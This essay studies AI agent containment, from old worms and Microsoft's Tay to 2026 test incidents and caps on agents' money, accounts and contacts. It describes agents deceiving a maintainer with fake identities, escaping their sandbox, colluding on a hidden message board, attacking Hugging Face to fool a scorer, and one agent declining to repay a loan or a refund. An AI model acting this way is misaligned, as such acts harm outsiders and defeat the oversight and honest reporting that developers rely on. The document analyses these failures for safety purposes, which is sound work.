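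Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist messages within hours of its release. According to *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, a student newspaper, anyone could make Tay repeat a message by asking it to. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay eventually produced offensive conversations of its own, so the repeat function probably doesn't explain all of its offensive messages.

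Tay's messages harmed people who saw them or belonged to the groups they insulted. Microsoft controlled the chatbot and took it offline within two days. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Lee had promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. Outsiders could not check whether Microsoft had met that condition, though they could easily see whether RIPE NCC announced its next experiment in advance.

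### What recurs

The table compares the four cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| | PARC worm | Morris worm | Routing experiment | Tay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Had anyone tested the limits in realistic conditions?** | Apparently not | Apparently not | Only on RIPE NCC's own software | Not against this abuse |
| **Where was the weakness?** | In the worm | In the worm and in other people's computers | In other people's routers | In the chatbot |
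| **When did the experimenters learn of the harm?** | The next morning | Soon after release | After the planned end | By the next day |
| **What stopped it?** | The stop message | Programmers at other institutions | The timetable | Microsoft took it offline |

In three of the cases, the trouble depended on how many machines or people were involved. The copies of Morris's worm checked one another too often only on a large network. The routing experiment caused trouble only when a route passed through certain routers, and Tay failed when a crowd set out to embarrass it. A small test with friendly participants would probably have missed all three problems. The PARC worm is an exception, because one corrupted copy seems to have been enough to cause the trouble.

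Experimenters also can't inspect everything their work touches. RIPE NCC had no list of every router on the internet and the software it ran. Morris knew other people's computers had flaws, since he was exploiting them, but not how they would perform when running dozens of copies of his program. In both cases the experimenters could check their own work carefully and still be wrong about the result.

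The limits that failed in the PARC worm and Morris's 1988 worm relied on each program to track its own spread correctly. The PARC worm had to count its segments, and Morris's worm had to detect its other copies. The limits that held didn't depend on the program working properly. Even a corrupted copy of the PARC worm had no software for writing to a disk, and RIPE NCC's experiment ended on time, before its staff knew about the damage.

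The stop message at Xerox PARC worked, but people still had to restart 100 computers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows that a team also has to make sure a system stays off, which is harder if the test version can reach the public.

Only Morris had no working way to stop his experiment, and it took two days to bring under control. The comparison with PARC is imperfect because his worm also spread to many more places. But Morris made the problem worse by weakening his own safeguard with the one-in-seven rule, so that administrators couldn't use it to keep the worm out. Other researchers may be tempted to weaken their safeguards if they worry that people will interfere with an experiment.

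### Four failures and no total

These four cases show how experiments escape, but not how often, because people remember them for having gone wrong. It would take about 40 experiments to produce four escapes if one in ten escaped, or about 40,000 if one in 10,000 did, and we couldn't tell which from the accounts of the four cases.

The sources also describe experiments that attracted little attention because nothing went wrong. Shoch and Hupp used their later worms to display a cartoon of the day, place wake-up calls and test up to 120 machines at once. They also describe Creeper, a program from the early 1970s that moved between computers on the internet's forerunner, and a later version that sometimes copied itself. Another program, Reaper, searched for the copies and logged them out. Shoch and Hupp report no accident with Creeper, but they say their history is probably incomplete.

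RIPE NCC had been sending out experimental routes since 2002. In 2007 it became the second network in the world to use a new, longer type of network number, which older equipment could also have mishandled. Romijn mentions no disruption from any of this. Those eight mostly quiet years may have made the 2010 experiment look safer than it was, because routine announcements are very weak evidence of how routers will handle unfamiliar data.

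Some failures must also be missing from the record. Shoch and Hupp could have left out the night their experiment went wrong, since their paper was mostly about successes. RIPE NCC could describe its disruption in detail because it already ran monitoring stations around the world, which few experimenters have. There is no reliable count of the computers infected by the Morris worm, even though it is the most famous of the four cases. The true rate of escapes could therefore be higher than these cases suggest, or far lower.

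The record is better evidence about which limits work. A limit that holds while everything around it is failing has been tested harder than one that was never challenged. The missing disk software and the fixed end time both held in those conditions, though two examples are very few.

### Programs that couldn't look for a way round

The comparison with AI agents fails because none of these programs pursued a goal by inventing new methods. Tay came closest, since its replies depended on what people wrote to it, but it didn't try to defeat its safeguards. The PARC worm had no way to ignore the stop message. Leaving out the disk software was enough to keep the worm from using the disks because it couldn't obtain that software itself. The AI Village's agents can install software on their computers, so leaving a program out might only delay them.

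Morris's worm had several ways of breaking into a computer and could try another when one failed, so it may look more like an agent. But Morris had found all of these methods himself and written them into the program. Once programmers had taken one copy apart, they knew what the others would do, and the same fixes worked everywhere. If a researcher blocks one of an agent's methods, the agent may try something nobody wrote down in advance, and a second copy of the same agent may try something else.

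Agents also have some advantages over these programs. The PARC worm could not detect that it was crashing people's computers, whereas a capable agent could read an angry message from an administrator and stop. Both worms copied themselves from machine to machine, which an agent running on its developer's servers can't easily do. The old cases therefore probably exaggerate how fast an agent's mistake would spread and understate how hard its actions are to predict.

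An agent can also fail in the same ways as these earlier experiments. It might accidentally crash a service by sending a valid request unlike any the service has received before, as RIPE NCC did. Better judgment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent would know no more about the hidden fault than RIPE NCC knew about Cisco's. Unlike the earlier experiments, an agent may also search for such faults deliberately, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they found a way out of their test.

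## What agents under test did to real targets in 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. But AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were common practice, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

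Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These runs are the most direct evidence so far on whether safeguards that were good enough for older agents still work with newer ones.

### A maintainer who refused the code

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

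The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. In another case, an agent left a public message offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only people's vigilance had stopped the agent.

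On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw through their general monitoring that data was leaving through an anonymity network, and they ended every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs. All seven worked under much the same controls, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal. The comparison is rough because most of the out-of-scope actions came from one long effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Even if the 44 runs had been independent, finding no out-of-scope runs among them would be consistent with a true rate of about 7%.

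### What AISI thinks went wrong

AISI's explanation starts with the agents' persistence on a hard task. When one approach failed, they tried another. AISI had never told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, it had accidentally made the task harder with a faulty prompt, which led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going out of scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

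Nor had AISI told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

AISI's most important admission is that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In May, AISI had reported that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete both of its cyber ranges of the time. The model solved one range in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had therefore measured the improvement itself about two months before the incident, but it left the agents' internet access unchanged.

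This is close to what the argument from clumsiness predicts, and it happened at an organisation that specialises in testing dangerous abilities.

### When the agent is told that the target is real

In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. It published a follow-up on 23 October (AISI, 2026). For the technical report behind the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

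Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers edited the summary to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 attacked about as often as before, according to The Indian Express. Its bad arguments always led to the conclusion that the targets were simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

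The model was right that the recreated test was a simulation, and the experiment can't show what Mythos 5 would do if it were fully convinced that a person was real. But Järviniemi and colleagues criticise the reasons it gave, which would have been just as bad in July, when the people were real. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation.

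In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not the chance of an attack in a fresh run. The comparison does suggest that models in the same position can differ widely in how readily they attack.

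Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). If it was awareness, the models' good results are weak evidence of how they would treat strangers outside a test.

### Nine weeks of warnings before Hugging Face

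Unlike AISI's agents, which used internet access that AISI had given them, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same month were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation he took part in, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5%.

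The trouble had started long before July. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One tried to get around the internet block during training and failed; others began leaving one another notes on an internal software service | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed around this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was |
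| 26–27 June | They gained administrator control of the software service | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym run; on-call responders advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Staff took it offline, withdrew credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | They found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
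| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | None until an alert on 19 July |

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

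Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They then reasoned that the scoring program might check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although news reports have described the attack as a search for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

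The agents often recognised the problem in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in the attack because they expected it to help the group, even though they realised that it was unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The company would have needed much the same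 clean-up whatever the agent's motive.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but the company had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

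Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack on the company with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for the attacking agents.

### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.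 The models used basic techniques to exploit weaknesses such as poor passwords.

The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
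- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

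Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably the models act as their developers intend), mainly because the models had been misled about where they were. That was a fair reading of parts of the July evidence, though it never fitted Opus 4.7 very well. The October findings make it harder to accept for Mythos 5, because correcting the model's information about its target didn't reduce its attacks.

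Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's agents went out of scope in one run out of 12. The rates aren't comparable, because AISI also counted unsanctioned actions other than break-ins. Anthropic found its cases in a later review. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review these cases would probably have stayed unknown.

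Meta then disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*; Center for AI Safety newsletter). The Indian Express also lists Google and Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The table leaves out Google's case because a mention in that list doesn't establish how serious it was.

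| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended internet access** | Open | None, apart from a service for installing software | None | Apparently none |
| **Safeguards off** | Cyber classifiers | Cyber classifiers and other product safeguards | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Unclear |
| **What happened** | Agents tried to deceive people into accepting malicious code | Agents got past the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face | Models used a connection left open by mistake and broke into three organisations | A model used a connection left open by mistake and attacked another company |
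| **Who noticed** | AISI's general security monitoring | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | Apparently Meta |
| **Harm** | None found, beyond limited effects | Loss of credentials, private code and some internal data | Loss of credentials, exposed data, and malicious code on 15 systems | A breach at one company |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught or blocked the behaviour seen in their tests. That is plausible, but it is their own assessment. The Center for AI Safety also mentions a small case from ordinary use, in which an OpenClaw agent hacked into a gym's administrative system after its user asked it to book a class.

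### Capability or negligence

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". On this reading, agents have become capable enough to defeat controls that used to be adequate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments would be a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

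Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, disagrees. He told the Associated Press that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax" and that no security engineer would have let the system run. In the same article, which Boston 25 News carried, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade also called the attack an example of negligence. He is a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

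We could better tell the two readings apart if we knew whether older agents would have stayed within bounds under the same controls, and whether ordinary good practice would have stopped the newer ones. The evidence differs by incident.

Anthropic's and Meta's cases fit the negligence reading best. An agent needs no special skill to use a connection that someone has left open, and Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs would have helped. But the damage also depended on the model's capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weaker model with which Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025, would probably have done much less with the same open connection.

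OpenAI's case is harder because its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software service, and a team isn't negligent merely because its software has an unknown flaw. In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and withdrew the agents' credentials, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests restarted. This supports Cotra's view that closing one hole at a time won't work against agents that keep looking for another.

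OpenAI had left the agents a shared service that was connected to the internet, so one kind of flaw was enough to break their isolation. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from that environment and initially blocked all outgoing traffic. Neither step required new technology, so OpenAI could have taken both in May, although they would have made research less convenient because agents need to install software.

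The missed warnings are the strongest evidence of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in all these incidents was a lack of monitoring. That describes AISI and Anthropic well, but OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the alert to the right test and let the test continue. More alerts wouldn't have helped unless someone had been ready to stop the run.

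So capability probably explains how OpenAI's agents first got out, and negligence explains why they were still able to do so in July.

AISI's incident is the best evidence for the capability explanation, because its staff had deliberately made a choice that seemed reasonable with earlier models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought monitoring should have been running from the start. Even here, the two explanations overlap, because keeping the old arrangement after AISI measured the jump in ability in May was an avoidable mistake.

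The argument that capability explains these incidents is also incomplete, because nobody knows how often older agents did similar things unnoticed. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, and AISI is still auditing its past tests. If these searches find many unsanctioned actions by weaker models, the July incidents will look more like an old problem that had become serious enough to notice than a sudden change.

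Both readings give too little weight to what the models were inclined to do. Misra said that the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do", and OpenAI's findings partly support him. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then rewarded those attempts. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to cooperate. But OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to communicate at all, so "exactly" is too strong. Hobbhahn pointed out that AI companies have enormous financial reasons to get rid of such behaviour and still haven't managed it, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only cause.

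The model of expected harm separates the chance that an agent attempts something from the chance that it succeeds. AISI's figures of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol mostly measure attempts, since the worst attempts failed. A researcher who replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos 5 and changed nothing else might see seven times as many attempts. Benchmark scores for hacking ability wouldn't necessarily predict that increase.

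An outside review could settle more of the dispute. METR has argued that an independent investigation should establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes (The Decoder). METR's own agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards' effectiveness and covered only 26 June to 13 July, so its investigators couldn't judge whether OpenAI had been negligent in May. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators didn't think the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

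AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too. That review doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of October, and AISI's and Anthropic's follow-ups that month were mainly about the model's behaviour. The most useful next steps would be for METR to see how AISI decided to keep the internet access after its May results, and for someone to run older models through an isolated copy of the July test to see whether they try the same things.

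## Whether caps on money, accounts and reach limit the harm

Researchers can make an experiment safer by limiting how much money an agent starts with, which accounts it gets and whom it may contact. But a cap on any of these reduces only the harm the agent does by using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on software flaws, so a tight budget would not have stopped them.

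### A shop whose email went nowhere

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It had a starting balance and, according to its prompt, would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

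Claudius ran its shop badly, selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, giving discount codes to people who pestered it and giving some goods away. But it could lose only what the shop had, so the budget limited this kind of damage fairly well.

The cap on contacts did more to protect outsiders. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real email, and Andon Labs secretly posed as the wholesaler. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, and then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. With a working email account, Claudius could have bothered any supplier it found online during this episode.

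The shop's balance did not limit what customers could lose, though. For a time, Claudius told them to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. If the account had belonged to a stranger, customers could have lost money without the shop spending any.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that Claudius now had a web browser and could create payment links. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to check every purchase.

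This check worked only for purchases. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as Claudius's chief executive, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell below, the customer would pay the shop. The shop could gain at most $260, because the price of onions can't fall below zero. Its possible loss had no limit, because it would lose another $400 for every dollar the price per pound rose.

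The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Another time, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Neither deal began with a payment, so the purchase check would not have caught either one. Other employees happened to read the conversations and objected.

Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to outwit the agent stocking a vending machine in their newsroom. The agent had $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A $1,000 budget keeps mistakes like these small.

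### Why a starting budget isn't a ceiling

Suppose an agent starts with $500, spends it, and then earns and spends $100 a week. After 50 weeks it has spent $5,500 without ever holding more than $500. To limit its spending to $500, researchers would have to cap the total that leaves its account, because a $500 cap on its opening balance, or on its balance at any moment, would still let it spend $5,500.

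An agent can get more money without earning it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created, received about $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in July 2024. According to index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency called GOAT that October and sent some to the chatbot's wallet. Truth Terminal began to promote the coin after another user encouraged it to. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* disputes the popular story that the chatbot invented GOAT after receiving the bitcoin and became rich.

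CoinGape reported that Truth Terminal's GOAT holdings had grown from $20,000 to more than $500,000, and that its whole portfolio was worth over $1 million. index.vn later put the wallet at $40 million, 800 times the original grant. Both outlets are of uncertain reliability, and both valued the coins at a market price that would probably have collapsed if anyone had tried to sell them all. Even so, the size of the grant was a poor guide to how much the chatbot would eventually hold, because strangers could add to its wallet whenever they liked.

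Agents can also borrow. In the summer of 2026, the Village's Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana. It borrowed about 5,000 mana from another user and bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The Village's blog describes this in a post that AI Digest lists as *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*, and floomf2653 reconstructs it from the Village's recordings in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*.

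On 6 August, a day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 found that it had hallucinated two of Sinner's Grand Slam titles. It considered selling its bets at a loss to repay the lender. Two hours later, someone broke into its account and transferred out most of its mana. Other users then sent it mana, including one gift of 5,000, which left its balance higher than before the break-in. Many of these gifts came with requests to repay the loan, since Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message.

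By then another Village agent, GLM-5.2, had described the requests as a coordinated pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day it said it wouldn't repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount, because doing so would "directly contradict my goal".

Nobody lost real money, but if the loan had been in dollars, a lender would have gone unpaid and other people would have been drawn into covering the debt. The episode also shows that an outsider can take over whatever researchers give an agent. This is a good reason to keep the endowment small, because a cap also limits what a thief can steal or misuse.

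Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) allows users to borrow up to 100% of their net worth from the platform in total and 10% of it a day, with at most 5% on any one market. An account worth 500 mana could borrow 50 mana a day. But the limits don't cover loans from other users, and a large gift raises them because they are percentages of net worth.

Some agents turn money down. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 credit card each and told them to spend it as they wished. Seven refused, and three donated the money to charity. The experiment was small and lighthearted, and researchers would be unwise to rely on agents refusing money. In the same Village, on the same market, one agent refused every loan it was offered while another borrowed thousands.

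### What a $500 card leaves open

Researchers who don't want an agent to spend more than $500 can give it a prepaid card with $500 on it, no overdraft and no way to add money. If the agent has no other funds, it can't exceed the limit, because the card company will refuse any payment larger than the remaining balance, whatever the agent's reasons. The table below, whose dollar amounts are invented, shows what the agent could still do.

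| What the agent does | Charged to the card | Possible cost to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $500 of useless stock | $500 | None |
| Promises to cover price rises on 4,000 pounds of onions | $0 | $8,000 if the price rises by $2 a pound |
| Emails 100 people a false accusation against a shop | $0 | $20,000 in lost sales |
| Publishes a faulty program that 15 companies install | $0 | $30,000 if each spends $2,000 on repairs |

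The purchase uses up the whole budget and harms only the researchers. The other three actions cost nothing, so the agent could do all of them with no money left. A $500 limit caps the loss for whoever pays the bill, but it is almost no guide to how much the agent could harm other people online.

In February 2026 the cryptocurrency lender Moonwell deployed a faulty update, with some of its code written or edited with Claude Opus 4.6. The update valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, so people could repay about $1 of debt and collect collateral worth thousands of dollars. Traders Union's *Claude Opus 4.6 linked to $1.78 mln crypto exploit* puts the losses at $1.78 million. This wasn't an open-world experiment, and Moonwell's approval process let the update through. But the loss depended on how much money the code controlled, not on what the code cost to write.

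Moonwell then cut the maximum people could borrow to almost nothing. This kind of cap would have helped more than any other kind if it had been in place beforehand, because it applied to the system the code could damage rather than to the budget of whoever wrote the code.

An agent can also do harm by keeping money it owes. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, ahead of two rival models. It agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but never paid, because "every dollar matters" (TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*). A spending cap can't prevent this and might encourage it, since an agent short of money has more reason to avoid paying what it owes. The same model refused to repay its mana for a similar reason.

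### Accounts, computing power and running time

Taking away an account quickly stops whatever the agent was doing through it. This is less effective at limiting what the agent does next, because an agent can use one account to open others. The Village's agents used their Google accounts to join Substack and Twitter. Shared accounts also make it harder to stop just one agent. The Village's agents all publish websites through one Cloudflare credential, so Sage can't take it from one careless agent without taking it from the rest.

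Limits on computing power restrict how many copies of an agent can run and how much they can attempt. This helps with incidents like OpenAI's, where hundreds of agents shared what they had found, but helps less with harm that a single agent can do in a few steps. A capable agent might also get computing power elsewhere, by using a free hosting service or breaking into a machine. ARC was testing for roughly this ability when it asked GPT-4 to rent a server.

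Running time is easy to limit because Sage's own server has to start every turn. But a few minutes can be enough to do harm. Claude Opus 4.5 took six minutes to email Rob Pike, so a limit of one hour a day would still leave time for ten such emails. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* records 57,576 computer actions by that agent in 740 hours, or about 78 an hour. At that pace, an agent could take about eight actions in six minutes.

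Short sessions don't help much if the agent remembers what it was doing, as Opus 4.5 did when it wrote Pike's email over several sessions. Kokotajlo estimated in *My pitch for the AI Village* that the agents could have done their first 64 days' work in eight days of continuous running. A cap on daily hours therefore mainly slows agents down, which helps staff notice trouble only if they use the extra time to read the logs.

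Some effects carry on while the agent is switched off. A website stays up overnight, people keep installing a program, and interest builds up on a debt.

### Whom an agent may write to

The Village has an approval step in which staff let a message through only if it offers its recipient substantial value. This is one of the more carefully designed limits on contact. A person makes the decision, as Willison wanted, and the step would almost certainly have stopped the thank-you emails. It is less suited to messages that help the recipient at someone else's expense. A false warning that a named person is planning violence could do that person great damage, but staff might approve it because such a warning would be very valuable to its recipients if it were true. Staff would also need to check the facts.

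The rule's two exemptions leave considerable gaps. Exempting replies is reasonable, since people who write first have invited an answer, but it does nothing to protect an agent from manipulation. In *Agents of Chaos*, participants approached Ash and talked it into handing over other people's emails. The Village's exemption would have let Ash send those replies without approval.

The other exemption covers messages to AI agents outside the Village. An outside agent may have its own mailbox and no rule against contacting strangers, so a message to it can reach people indirectly. The loan shows how easily agents act as go-betweens. On 6 August, Claude Opus 4.5 messaged three Manifold users on behalf of Opus 4.6 and asked them to send money, according to floomf2653. It later passed a demand back to Opus 4.6 but didn't tell one of the users that Opus 4.6 had refused it. The next day it read its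 own messages, didn't recognise them and suspected that someone had hacked it.

Publishing should have its own limit, because staff can consider who will receive an email, but nobody knows who will read a web page or run a program. The outreach rule also covers posts on websites meant for people, but Binksmith doesn't mention the sites that the agents build themselves. Sage could let the agents publish freely on pages that search engines don't index and require approval before they publish anything more widely, though this would mean fewer visitors and less to learn from them.

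Another approach is to charge for each message, as Manifold does with its 10 mana fee, so that a cap on spending also caps reach. An agent with 500 mana could send 50 messages, and its recipients would be paid for the interruption. Email is free, so a $500 budget allows as many messages as the mail provider will deliver.

### Limits an agent can ignore

Whether a cap works depends heavily on what happens when the agent disregards it. Claudius could not have emailed a real wholesaler, because its email tool wasn't connected to anything. In the Village, if staff turn down a request for outreach, the system prompts the agent not to send the message. The agent still has a Gmail account and a browser, so the approval step, as Binksmith describes it, works only if the agent obeys the prompt.

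Sage could enforce this limit by having the mail server hold every outgoing message until staff released it. The agent would still need some instruction because, as Willison realised, an agent with a browser can sign up for free webmail elsewhere. The instruction would cover routes overlooked by whoever set up the hold, which would still block messages sent through the server if the agent ignored the instruction.

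Researchers can reduce that dependence on instructions by blocking webmail sites or allowing only an approved list of addresses. Each restriction leaves the agents with less of the open world, and it still fails if they can get around the block, as OpenAI's agents did with enforced limits on their internet access.

Supervision by another AI model is a weak substitute for an enforced limit. In Project Vend, an agent called Seymour Cash was supposed to control how much another agent, Claudius, gave away. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. The figures also suggest that when discounts and free items were restricted,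 refunds and store credits partly replaced them.

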